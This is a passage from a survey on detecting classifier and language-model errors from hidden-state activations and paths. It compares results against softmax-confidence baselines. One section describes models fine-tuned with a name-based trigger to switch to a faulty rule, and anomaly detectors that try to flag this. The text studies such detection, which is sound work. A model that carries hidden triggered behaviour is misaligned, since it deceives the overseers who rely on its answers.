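Linking the clusters to the classes turns the memberships into a rough estimate of each class's probability at that layer. The estimates from all the chosen layers form a table, and the final score measures how closely this table matches the typical one for the predicted class. For example, an image that the network classifies as a cat gets a low score if the estimates from its middle layers favor "dog" when those for other cat images favor "cat".

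The division in the formula removes information about distance. If two clusters have densities of 0.03 and 0.01 at a new state, the memberships are 0.75 and 0.25. If the state is so far away that both densities are a million times smaller, the memberships are the same. MACS therefore mainly measures whether the layers support the predicted class in the usual way, and is less sensitive to how far the activations are from those of the training data. This may suit ordinary misclassified inputs, which often lie between classes.

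Capelli and colleagues report that MACS detected misclassified, unfamiliar and adversarial images better than the best existing methods on VGG16 and a vision transformer, and needed much less computation. For ordinary mistakes, the methods they compared it with included softmax confidence, which they call a strong baseline, and two methods that refine the softmax output. If other groups confirm this result, it would be the clearest case so far of hidden states revealing ordinary mistakes better than confidence does. The current evidence comes from two networks and from tests by the method's developers. They also write that nobody had tried detectors of unfamiliar or adversarial images on ordinary mistakes, but Jaeger and colleagues had already reported such results for the Mahalanobis method.

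Other researchers remain sceptical. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the field and reports that elaborate alternatives have rarely outperformed simple confidence scores at detecting failures, and that small corrections after training can often fix the remaining weaknesses of softmax confidence. It describes hidden-state scores such as the Mahalanobis distance as designed more for detecting unfamiliar inputs than misclassification. It also cites a benchmark on medical images from sources different from those used in training, in which no single score, including softmax confidence, was always best.

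### The tests side by side

The table lists the main tests of hidden-state methods on wrong answers, including three from earlier sections. The large differences mostly come from studies that had no confidence baseline.

| Study | Wrong answers tested | Baseline | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Ordinary digits | Overall error rate of 1.2% | 10.7% to 31.7% of flagged answers were wrong |
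| Jiang and colleagues, using hidden states | Ordinary images from four datasets | The network's own confidence | Little or no gain |
| Kim and colleagues | Ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 images | Random order | Higher accuracy on less surprising images |
| Pardo and colleagues | Ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 images | None | Estimated error 100 to 1,000 times higher for misclassified digits, with more overlap on CIFAR-10 |
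| Annett and colleagues | Adversarial images, with no separate figure for ordinary mistakes | Output probabilities | AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74, but a reversed baseline would reach 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Myllyaho and colleagues | Ordinary images of clothing | None | Median count 2% to 58% higher for wrong answers in the convolutional networks |
| Guérin and colleagues | Ordinary, altered, adversarial and new images together | Six monitors against one another, including softmax confidence | Highest recall for the box monitor |
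| Jaeger and colleagues | Ordinary images from six datasets | Softmax confidence | No gain, with an AURC 1.3 to 14 times as high for the Mahalanobis distance |
| Capelli and colleagues | Ordinary images, two networks | Softmax confidence and two refinements of it | A gain, according to the developers |

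## Ordinary activations with errors, and unusual activations without them

Even a perfect measure of how unusual an activation is would be a mediocre error detector, because many unusual activations accompany correct answers and some errors come from entirely typical activations. A calculation with one neuron and two classes shows how large both effects can be.

### Two classes on one neuron

Suppose a neuron's activation $x$ is normally distributed in each of two equally common classes, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −2 for class A and +2 for class B. The network predicts B whenever $x$ is above 0. No rule based on $x$ alone makes fewer mistakes, but this one still misclassifies 2.3% of inputs. The table shows where the errors lie among 10,000 inputs.

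| Position of the activation | Inputs | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 of the boundary | 1,573 | 214 | 13.6% |
| Within 1 of the predicted class's mean | 6,840 | 13 | 0.2% |
| More than 1 beyond that mean, away from the boundary | 1,587 | 0 | 0.0% |

A departure score that flags every activation more than 1 from the predicted class's mean covers the top and bottom rows. It catches 94% of the errors, but only 6.8% of the 3,160 flagged inputs are errors. Flagging only the activations within 1 of the boundary catches the same errors with a precision of 13.6%, because it leaves out the outer tails. For example, an activation of 4 is unusual because it is two standard deviations from B's mean, but it is so far from A that the prediction B is almost certainly right.

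In this example the probability of class B is $1/(1+e^{-4x})$, which is 98.2% at $x = 1$. Flagging activations within 1 of the boundary is therefore the same as flagging answers with confidence below 98.2%. This may partly explain why softmax confidence was better than the Mahalanobis distance at detecting errors in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark.

More neurons make the problem worse. If 99 neurons are added that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and have the same mean in both classes, the squared distance of a correctly classified input from its class mean averages about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The average for misclassified inputs is only 1.9 higher. Variation in the added neurons hides the contribution of the neuron that determines the classification.

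### Overlapping classes

Moving the two means to −1 and +1 makes the classes overlap more and raises the error rate to 15.9%. Nearly all the errors lie within 1 of the wrong class's mean. The departure score catches only 0.9% of the errors, with a precision of 0.8%. Picking inputs at random would give a precision of 15.9%, so here an unusual activation is a sign that the answer is right. Flagging activations within 1 of the boundary still catches 86% of the errors, with a precision of 28%.

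These errors don't result from poor training, since the boundary is already in the best possible place. Better inputs or other neurons might separate the classes, but a different measure of how unusual the same neuron's activation is would not.

### Wrong labels

Some correct answers are counted as errors because the test label is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten test sets and had people check them. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images has 330 wrong labels, and a network gives the true class for 9,900 images, including those 330. Scoring against the recorded labels gives 430 errors, and 330 of them are correct answers that probably have ordinary activations. A good detector should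 not flag these, but the evaluation will count each one as a miss.

Wrong labels in the training data cause real errors. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, randomly changed 5% of the labels in four sets of medical images and trained networks on the result. They then compressed the last hidden states to a few dimensions and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each labelled class, with a method that tolerates outliers. For each training image they computed

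$$\Lambda(h) = \frac{f_{\text{other}}(h)}{f_{\text{given}}(h)},$$

where $f_{\text{given}}$ is the density of the class on the label and $f_{\text{other}}$ that of the other class. They flagged the label if this ratio was above 2.

On chest X-rays, the method used a pretrained DenseNet and found 84.7% of the wrong labels, and 84.1% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Most of the mislabelled X-rays therefore had hidden states that were ordinary for their true class and unusual only for the class on the label. On a much smaller set of breast images, the method found only 7.4% of the wrong labels.

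In another test on the X-rays, Chaudhry and colleagues changed 10% of the labels, removed the images their method flagged and retrained the network. Test errors fell by 33.8%. Wrong training labels had evidently caused many of the test errors, although the test images were not unusual. Real labelling mistakes may behave differently from random ones, because people probably mislabel confusing images more often.

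Mislabelled training images can also end up in a detector's reference set. Cheng and colleagues keep only the training inputs that the network classifies correctly, but a mislabelled image passes this check if the network has memorised its wrong label.

A label can also be wrong because no available class fits. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image separately, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They agreed that 655 images showed something identifiable that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes, so any class a classifier chooses for these images is wrong. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, but was labelled "electric ray".

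Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each, setting the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. Even the best detector for each classifier accepted between 64.4% and 80.2% of the 655 images. For the most accurate classifier, the best detector accepted 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% of NINCO, the set of unfamiliar images that Müller and Hein used. The 655 images are an unusually hard test because human checkers had already judged them to belong to ImageNet classes. However, the researchers chose the best detector by its results on the same images, so a user who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

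### Misleading cues

A network can learn to rely on something that often appears with a class in the training data but isn't part of it. Suppose a bird classifier has one neuron that responds to water and another that responds to webbed feet, and it classifies a bird as a waterbird if the two activations sum to more than 2. Most waterbirds in training produce (3, 1), or (3, 0) if their feet are out of view, and most landbirds produce (0, 0). A landbird in front of a lake produces (3, 0), the same hidden state as a waterbird whose feet are out of view, so the network misclassifies it as a waterbird.

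*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) measured the effect of such cues with Waterbirds, a dataset that combines birds with land and water backgrounds. A network that relies on the background can confidently classify a boat on water as a bird. As the researchers strengthened the link between background and label in the training data, detection of unfamiliar images became much worse, even for images without the misleading background.

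Reliance on backgrounds can also make correct answers look suspicious. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the example of a network that associates grass with dogs, wolves and foxes. The network can assign high confidence to an image of a cat on grass, although cat is not a known class, and lower confidence to an image of a known class without its usual background.

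*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) distinguishes cues that point to one wrong class, such as a sea background for ships, from cues that weakly suggest several classes. Combining several networks helped with the weak cues. A weak cue may also be easier to detect because it can lower the network's confidence score, while a sea background can lead the network to confidently classify another object as a ship, with activations like those for real ships.

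### Missing features

Li and colleagues' classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those classes, but its hidden states barely distinguished dogs from cats. High accuracy on known classes therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the features needed to recognise other classes.

To see whether larger networks have the same problem, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones using the hidden states of networks trained on ImageNet. This "oracle" learned from labelled examples of both groups, which a normal detector doesn't have, but it still could not separate them completely. For the largest network tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes.

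A linear classifier can fail where another score succeeds, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible. For example, if familiar activations lie near 0 and unfamiliar ones near −5 and +5, a linear classifier is no better than guessing, while the distance from 0 separates them perfectly. The oracle's result shows that separation is difficult, but it doesn't prove that no function of the hidden state could do better.

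The last layer may lose some of the information needed to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, two-dimensional maps of one transformer's hidden states show the known classes separating more clearly with depth, but unfamiliar images overlapping more with familiar ones at the final state.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking directly whether the features a network needs for its answer are present. If they are absent, a monitor discards the answer, even when the image looks valid and the output has high confidence. This could catch cases where a necessary feature fails to activate. It could not check for a feature the network never learned, and a misleading cue would pass if the check treated it as a necessary feature.

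An attacker can also craft an adversarial input that produces ordinary-looking hidden activations. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) treats inputs designed to evade detectors as a separate problem.

### Harmless departures

Changes in lighting or style can make an input unlike the training data without changing the right answer or the network's ability to give it. Guérin and colleagues' brightened CIFAR-10 images are an example. The table shows how a ResNet-34's accuracy falls as the brightness increases, and the last column gives the precision of a detector that flags every brightened image.

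| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Wrong answers among flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% | none flagged |
| 2 | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62.1% |

Even at factor 4, more than a third of the warnings would lead to a correct answer being rejected. Images don't stop being ordinary at any particular level of brightness. Guérin and colleagues also cite a finding that new images almost never lie inside the region spanned by the training images, so even ordinary test images are outside the training data in a strict sense.

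These figures describe changes to the input, and the hidden states may change much less. Designers often want a network to ignore such changes. Convolutional layers respond to the same shape wherever it appears, and training on altered copies of images teaches a network to give the same answer for each copy. Khaitan and Banerjee found that stylised images also kept much of their class's activation pattern. If a network still classifies a changed input correctly, its later layers may therefore differ little from normal. A detector that uses those layers will then miss the change, but no warning was needed because the classification was correct.

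Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on altered images of known classes. Outlier exposure trains a network to give every known class the same probability on a chosen set of outliers. Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained with outlier exposure and one without. Outlier exposure improved detection of most sets of new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than 10%.

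### The case against out-of-distribution detectors

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure the wrong quantity. The goal is to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source than the training data. A distance score instead measures how far a hidden state lies from the training states, and a confidence score measures how sure the network is of its choice among the known classes. Either score can be accurate and still lead to the wrong conclusion about the source. The paper's main argument concerns supervised classifiers trained only to tell known classes apart, and the title of the conference version, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), specifies this.

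By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ comes from another source depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{other}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}.$$

A density score estimates only the density of familiar inputs, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio between unfamiliar and familiar inputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values that have mean 0 and unfamiliar values that have mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar values ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking them by $x$, with larger values more suspicious, gives 0.92, but choosing this ranking requires knowing which side of 0 the unfamiliar values lie on.

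The same difficulty arises in real hidden states. When Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose how many directions to keep for the Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife images.

Confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an image resembles the training data, because it can be low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network reasonably has low confidence in its predictions for them, even though they come from the same source as its training data. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also had as much confidence in their predictions for images of striped textures as for ordinary photographs.

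Li and colleagues examine the common remedies and find that none solves the problem. For example, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". The network then correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Measuring uncertainty about the network's weights does not help either, because this uncertainty shrinks as the network receives more data of a familiar kind, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible.

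The argument gives good reason not to treat distance or low confidence as proof of an unfamiliar source, but it doesn't show that detection must fail in every application. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) also concludes that perfect detection is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but gives algorithms for cases where detection is learnable. Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark that included one of the training classes among its "unfamiliar" inputs. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

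### Judging detectors by wrong answers

The best reply to Li and colleagues' argument is to judge monitors by the wrong answers they reject, as Guérin and colleagues had already proposed. A monitor meant only to prevent wrong answers does not need to determine where an input came from.

Some of the evidence against the detectors counts in their favor when the goal is to find errors. Low confidence on a photograph that shows several classes is a useful warning, because the network may choose a different class from the one on the label. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of a ResNet-50, found that softmax confidence is strongly related to whether the network classifies a familiar image correctly. This makes confidence more useful for finding errors but harder to use as a pure test of familiarity.

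Accepting an unfamiliar input can also be the right decision. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Thresholds on confidence-based scores that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI. Li and colleagues count these acceptances as failures, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART may have classified many of its examples correctly.

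The reply does not solve the problem of missing features. If dogs and cats produce the same hidden states, a monitor cannot reject the dogs without also rejecting the cats, however researchers score it. Every answer is wrong for inputs from new classes, so detecting errors on those inputs is the same task as detecting that they are unfamiliar.

Experiments by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that broader training can supply the missing features. They tested eight networks trained to match images with text, and gave each one the 1,000 ImageNet class names and a list of names from outside ImageNet. If $a(x,t)$ measures how well image $x$ matches name $t$, the score is

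$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x,t)}{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x,t) + \sum_{\text{outside}} a(x,t)}.$$

An image whose matches total 6 for known names and 2 for outside names scores 0.75. A low score marks an image as unfamiliar.

Without outside names, detectors using the best scores wrongly accepted an average of 77.8% of the 655 mislabelled images. The average fell to 13.8% when they had the correct names of what the images showed. The networks had therefore learned most of the necessary distinctions, but the detector needed the right names to use them. A real system would not know those names in advance. With language-model-generated names of things that resemble each ImageNet class, the networks still accepted 58.6% of the images.

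## Hidden-state paths and wrong answers in language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It can act as a classifier on multiple-choice questions. The prompt contains a question and four options and ends with "Answer:". Softmax then converts the model's scores for the tokens A, B, C and D into four probabilities. The letter with the highest probability is the predicted class, and a wrong letter is a misclassification. Softmax confidence is again the baseline.

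The answer letters have no meaning of their own, so questions whose answer is B don't share features the way photographs of cats do. Some path scores for image models compare an input with the usual path of its class, and these are therefore hard to apply here. Many studies of language models instead look at the shape of the path, such as how sharply it turns.

### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, and every layer adds an update to this list instead of replacing it. The running total is the *residual stream*, and its value after layer $l$ is the hidden state at that layer:

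$$r_l = r_{l-1} + a_l + m_l.$$

The attention update $a_l$ brings in information from other positions in the text. The update $m_l$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. If the hidden state is (1, 0), the attention update (0, 1) and the MLP update (2, 0), the new hidden state is (3, 1). The output layer turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

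All layers add to the same list, so all the hidden states have the same number of coordinates. Researchers can therefore subtract each state from the next, which is not possible across the stages of many image networks.

### A predictor built from layer updates

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, build a path from the MLP updates at the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. The path's position after layer $l$ is the sum of the updates so far:

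$$s_l = \sum_{k \le l} m_k.$$

The MLP updates are only part of the residual stream, which also includes the attention updates. The MLP updates were chosen because earlier research found that MLPs are important for storing and recalling facts.

Eleven features describe the path at each layer. The table shows six of them for two invented three-layer paths that both end at (6, 0). Path P's updates are all (2, 0), and path Q's are (0, 4), (6, 0) and (0, −4). In the formulas, $\mu$ is the average length of an update and $s_L$ is the endpoint. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means the opposite direction.

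| Feature | Formula | Layer | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative update magnitude | $\lVert m_l \rVert / \mu$ | 2 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Direction to final | $\cos(s_l, s_L)$ | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Consecutive cosine | $\cos(m_{l-1}, m_l)$ | 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Update-state alignment | $\cos(m_l, s_{l-1})$ | 3 | 1.00 | −0.55 |
| Orthogonal mass fraction | $\sqrt{1-\cos^2(m_l, s_L)}$ | 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
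| Cumulative coherence | $\lVert s_l \rVert / \sum_{k \le l} \lVert m_k \rVert$ | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Path P goes straight to the endpoint. Path Q starts off sideways, and its last update partly cancels the earlier ones, so it covers a distance of 14 but ends 6 from its start. Four of the eleven features can be calculated from the others at the same layer.

A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the answer is wrong:

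$$u(x) = \sigma\big(w^\top z(x) + b\big), \qquad z(x) = [\varphi(x),\; p(x)\,\varphi(x)].$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ contains the features of all the layers, $p(x)$ is the softmax confidence, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a probability. The products $p(x)\,\varphi(x)$ let a sharp turn count for more when the model is confident. A penalty during training makes the predictor sparse by setting many of the weights to zero.

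### Results on nine models

Eusebi and colleagues tested nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Each of the five datasets has 10,000 questions, and they kept 2,000 of these for testing. The predictor had a lower AURC than softmax confidence in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. In the other four, it was worse by at most 0.2 points on a scale of 100.

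The table gives the AURC on that scale, averaged over the nine models from the paper's results. The last column is for a larger predictor that received the full hidden states of all layers.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Path features | Full hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.1 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a situation continues) | 13.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
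| HaluDial (choosing a reply) | 23.3 | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| HaluSum (choosing a summary) | 34.2 | 17.4 | 10.8 |

The largest gain was 21.8 points, for the smallest Llama model on MMLU, where the AURC fell from 50.5 to 28.7. Gains tended to be larger where softmax confidence did worse. On the two "Halu" datasets, the full hidden states did better than the path features for all nine models, so the path features leave out much of the information about errors there. Without softmax confidence, the predictor still beat the baseline in 35 of the 45 combinations.

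The predictor had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 8,000 labelled answers per dataset, while softmax confidence used none. A fairer baseline would be a predictor trained on the same labels but given only the four output probabilities. Rounding may also have worsened the results for softmax confidence, as it did in the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues. For the newer 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, errors spiked among the highest-confidence answers on every dataset. Rounding could produce such a spike, but the paper does not examine this possibility.

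Still, the path features seem to contain some information that confidence lacks. When Eusebi and colleagues grouped answers with similar confidence, the predictor could separate right answers from wrong ones in most groups. Within a group, confidence itself was mostly close to guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5 to 0.6, which is partly expected because the answers in a group differ little in confidence.

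### A learned error signature

These results do not show that errors have atypical activations, because the predictor was trained on labelled errors and the pattern it found may be common. If a model gets half of the questions wrong, for instance, the paths of its wrong answers are as typical as those of its right ones.

The patterns also differed between tasks. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on HaluSum, large updates in the last quarter of the layers indicated a wrong answer, while updates that agreed with the running total indicated a right one. On CosmosQA the indicators were weaker and more spread out, and the strongest was sideways movement in the middle layers.

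Early alignment of a path with its endpoint can accompany either correct or wrong answers. On HaluSum, answers were less likely to be wrong when their paths already pointed toward the endpoint just past the middle of the network. Eusebi and colleagues also compare two MMLU answers from the same model, both with a confidence of about 0.97. The wrong answer was the one whose path pointed toward its endpoint unusually early, within the first third of the layers. A single pair is weak evidence, and the layers differ from those in the HaluSum result, but the contrast is a reason not to treat early alignment as a general sign of success or failure.

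### Comparing reasoning with past successes and failures

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, record the hidden states of all the layers just before the reasoning begins and again when it ends. The difference,

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}},$$

summarises how the reasoning changed the model's state. It uses only two points in the text, so it does not describe the route between them.

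They collected 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems for each model, and averaged the changes in each group. They classify a new solution as right if its change is closer to the average for right solutions than to the average for wrong ones. To measure closeness, they take the straight-line distance at each layer and average it over the layers.

Suppose a model has one layer with two neurons, and the average changes are (4, 0) for successes and (0, 4) for failures. A new change of (3, 1) counts as right. A change of (30, 1) is far from both averages, but it also counts as right because it is slightly closer to the success average. This classification is therefore another learned error signature, built from labelled failures.

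The table compares its accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict, which is calculated from the share of correct solutions. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and WebInstruct covers subjects such as physics, law and finance.

| Model | Test | More common verdict | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 1.5 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 80.9% |
| Nemotron | AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 85.2% |
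| Polaris, 4 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Polaris | AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 77.7% |
| Nemotron | WebInstruct | 68.4% | 60.4% |
| Polaris | WebInstruct | 56.1% | 59.2% |

The gain was large only for the smaller model on mathematics. If the counts printed with the results list right solutions first and wrong ones second, most of the smaller model's solutions on WebInstruct were wrong, and calling all of them wrong would have been more accurate than CLUE. Liang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge, and it did worse than CLUE in all six cases.

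A second experiment comes closer to testing departures. The researchers generated 64 solutions to each problem and ranked them by distance from the average success, ignoring the average failure. They then took the most common answer among the 16 closest solutions. For Nemotron on AIME 2024, this method reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for a vote among all 64 solutions. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the gain is four problems. DeepConf, which ranks solutions by the model's confidence, also scored 56.7%. For the largest model tested (8 billion parameters), both methods reached 93.3% on AIME 2024.

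Solution length could explain part of the effect, because wrong solutions to hard problems are often longer than right ones and the final hidden state may reflect how much text came before it. Liang and colleagues did not compare their score with length. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) treats length as a signal of correctness that complements the hidden states. It trains a predictor on 12 numbers summarizing the hidden-state path across reasoning steps, such as the size of the changes between steps, and reports matching or beating most baselines across three model families.

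The training method may also matter. Hidden-state paths separated right from wrong reasoning well in two models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, but barely did in two models trained to imitate worked solutions. With only two models of each kind, other differences between them could explain the result.

### Three path shapes in clinical notes

In Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, the path is a list of single numbers. Llama 3.1 8B reads a hospital discharge summary and decides whether the patient has a given disease. At every layer, the researchers feed the hidden state straight into the model's output layer, a technique called the *logit lens*. This gives a score for "Yes" and a score for "No", as if the model had to answer at that point. The margin at layer $l$ is

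$$g_l = z_l[\text{Yes}] - z_l[\text{No}],$$

and its size shows how strongly the model favours one answer. They compare the last layer with an earlier one, near the point where the model first develops a clear preference, and find three shapes:

- In *growing conviction*, both layers favour the same answer and the margin grows. Right and wrong predictions follow nearly identical paths.
- In *static conviction*, both layers favour the same answer but the margin grows little. Here the paths differ, because the margins of right predictions keep growing more than those of wrong ones.
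- In *internal conflict*, the two layers favour different answers. The paths of right and wrong predictions overlap completely.

The path therefore separates right from wrong predictions in only one of the three shapes. Qwen3 8B, from a different model family, showed the same shapes. In most of the wrong predictions with growing conviction, the path favours the true answer but the model writes something else. The prompt also allowed the answer "Questionable", which may explain some of these mismatches.

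Errors could still be more common in one shape than in another, even if the paths within a shape look alike. Sakib and colleagues do not report the error rate for each shape, because they use the shapes to decide which predictions to change.

Static conviction may also overlap with low confidence. If the margin grows from 1 to 1.3, a softmax over the two answers gives a confidence of only 0.79 at the last layer, whereas growth from 1 to 6 gives 0.998. But a margin that grows from 5 to 5.2 is also static, and its confidence is 0.995. The study does not test whether the shape reveals errors that low confidence would miss.

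### Scores that need no labelled errors

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, score an answer from its path alone. They average the hidden states over all the tokens of the answer, which gives one state $h_l$ per layer. For each step between layers, $M$ is the distance between the two states and $A$ is the angle between them, as seen from the origin. One version of the score is

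$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_l,h_{l+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)} - \frac{A(h_l,h_{l+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right).$$

A higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. The score rises when a path takes a longer detour and falls when it turns more. The table shows three invented paths that start at (1, 0), pass through one middle state and end at (0, 1).

| Middle state | Path length ÷ direct distance | Total turning ÷ direct angle | Score |
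|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (2, 2) | 3.16 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 1.85 | 3.00 | −0.57 |

A second version, CoE-C, treats each step as a vector with length $M$ and angle $A$, adds the vectors and measures the length of the sum. A single extreme value affects CoE-C less than it affects the first version.

Computing the score requires no training or labels, but Wang and colleagues used labels to choose its direction. They first compared right and wrong answers from one Qwen model on four datasets, all of which are among the six in the main test, and found that right answers had longer detours and less turning. However, choosing two signs, one for detour length and one for turning, leaves little room for overfitting, and the main test covers six other models with up to 72 billion parameters.

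The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the seven models. In each row, the "best other method" is the strongest of ten alternatives, which include softmax confidence.

| Domain | Softmax confidence | Best other method | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.752 |
| Reasoning | 0.546 | 0.552 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge | 0.545 | 0.561 | 0.637 | 0.639 |
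| Understanding | 0.583 | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.650 |

Both versions beat softmax confidence on average in every domain, but most of the values are still low. Softmax confidence is also a weaker baseline here than in multiple-choice tests with one-letter answers. The models wrote out their reasoning, and no single probability measures confidence in the final result when an answer runs to hundreds of tokens.

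CoE-R does not rank right answers above wrong ones for every model. For Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, its AUROC was 0.384, so it scored wrong answers higher than right ones more often than not. CoE-C reached 0.772 on the same answers. A user without labels could not have noticed that CoE-R was failing.

Chain-of-embedding shows that a score can find errors without labelled examples for each new task. But the method has no reference set to measure whether a path is unusual, so it does not show that errors are departures from usual paths. Its right answers also took longer detours, which seems to conflict with HaluSum, where more direct paths were a sign of a right answer. However, the two studies measure different things. Chain-of-embedding averages full hidden states over the whole answer, while HaluSum adds up MLP updates at one position.

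### Anomaly detection on "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, measured departures from normal internal activity. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one from another group, such as Bob. They trained a detector on easy questions with Alice-like names, which served as the normal cases. They then tested whether it could tell the two groups apart on hard questions with names it had not seen.

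The Mahalanobis distance from the normal hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Other activation-based scores mostly made the same distinctions. Results varied widely between tasks. For Llama, the average across all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on five other tasks. Llama had not learned the faulty rule properly on some of those tasks, so there was little to detect. But detection was also close to guessing on city populations and text sentiment, where Llama had learned the rule.

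These figures measure how well a detector recognises the use of the faulty rule rather than wrong answers. The faulty rule sometimes gives the same answer as the correct one. On those questions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 0.828 for Mistral and 0.750 for Llama, slightly higher than the 0.790 and 0.712 on questions where the two rules gave different answers. The detector therefore responds to the unusual way of answering, whether or not the answer is wrong. It may be useful for finding out how a model reached its answer, but it would raise many false alarms as an error detector.

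### Endpoints, text and hidden answers

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) compares a path over reasoning steps with its endpoint, using the model's outputs rather than its hidden states. The entropy at each step measures how uncertain the model is about the answer. One path signal is whether the entropy falls at every step, and a finer one counts the steps where it doesn't. Both were related to correctness, but the entropy at the last step alone outperformed the first signal in all eight comparisons and the second in seven. A similar result for hidden states would be strong evidence against path scores. *CoRE* (2025) defines the corresponding path, made of the last layer's hidden states at the end of each reasoning step.

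The text that the model writes is another possible alternative to hidden states for predicting wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of an answer, before the model had stated its choice, to predict whether that choice would be right. The AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for simple features of the text. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the gain of 0.243 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.129 to 0.365. A language model fine-tuned to judge the visible text predicted correctness better than the hidden states did.

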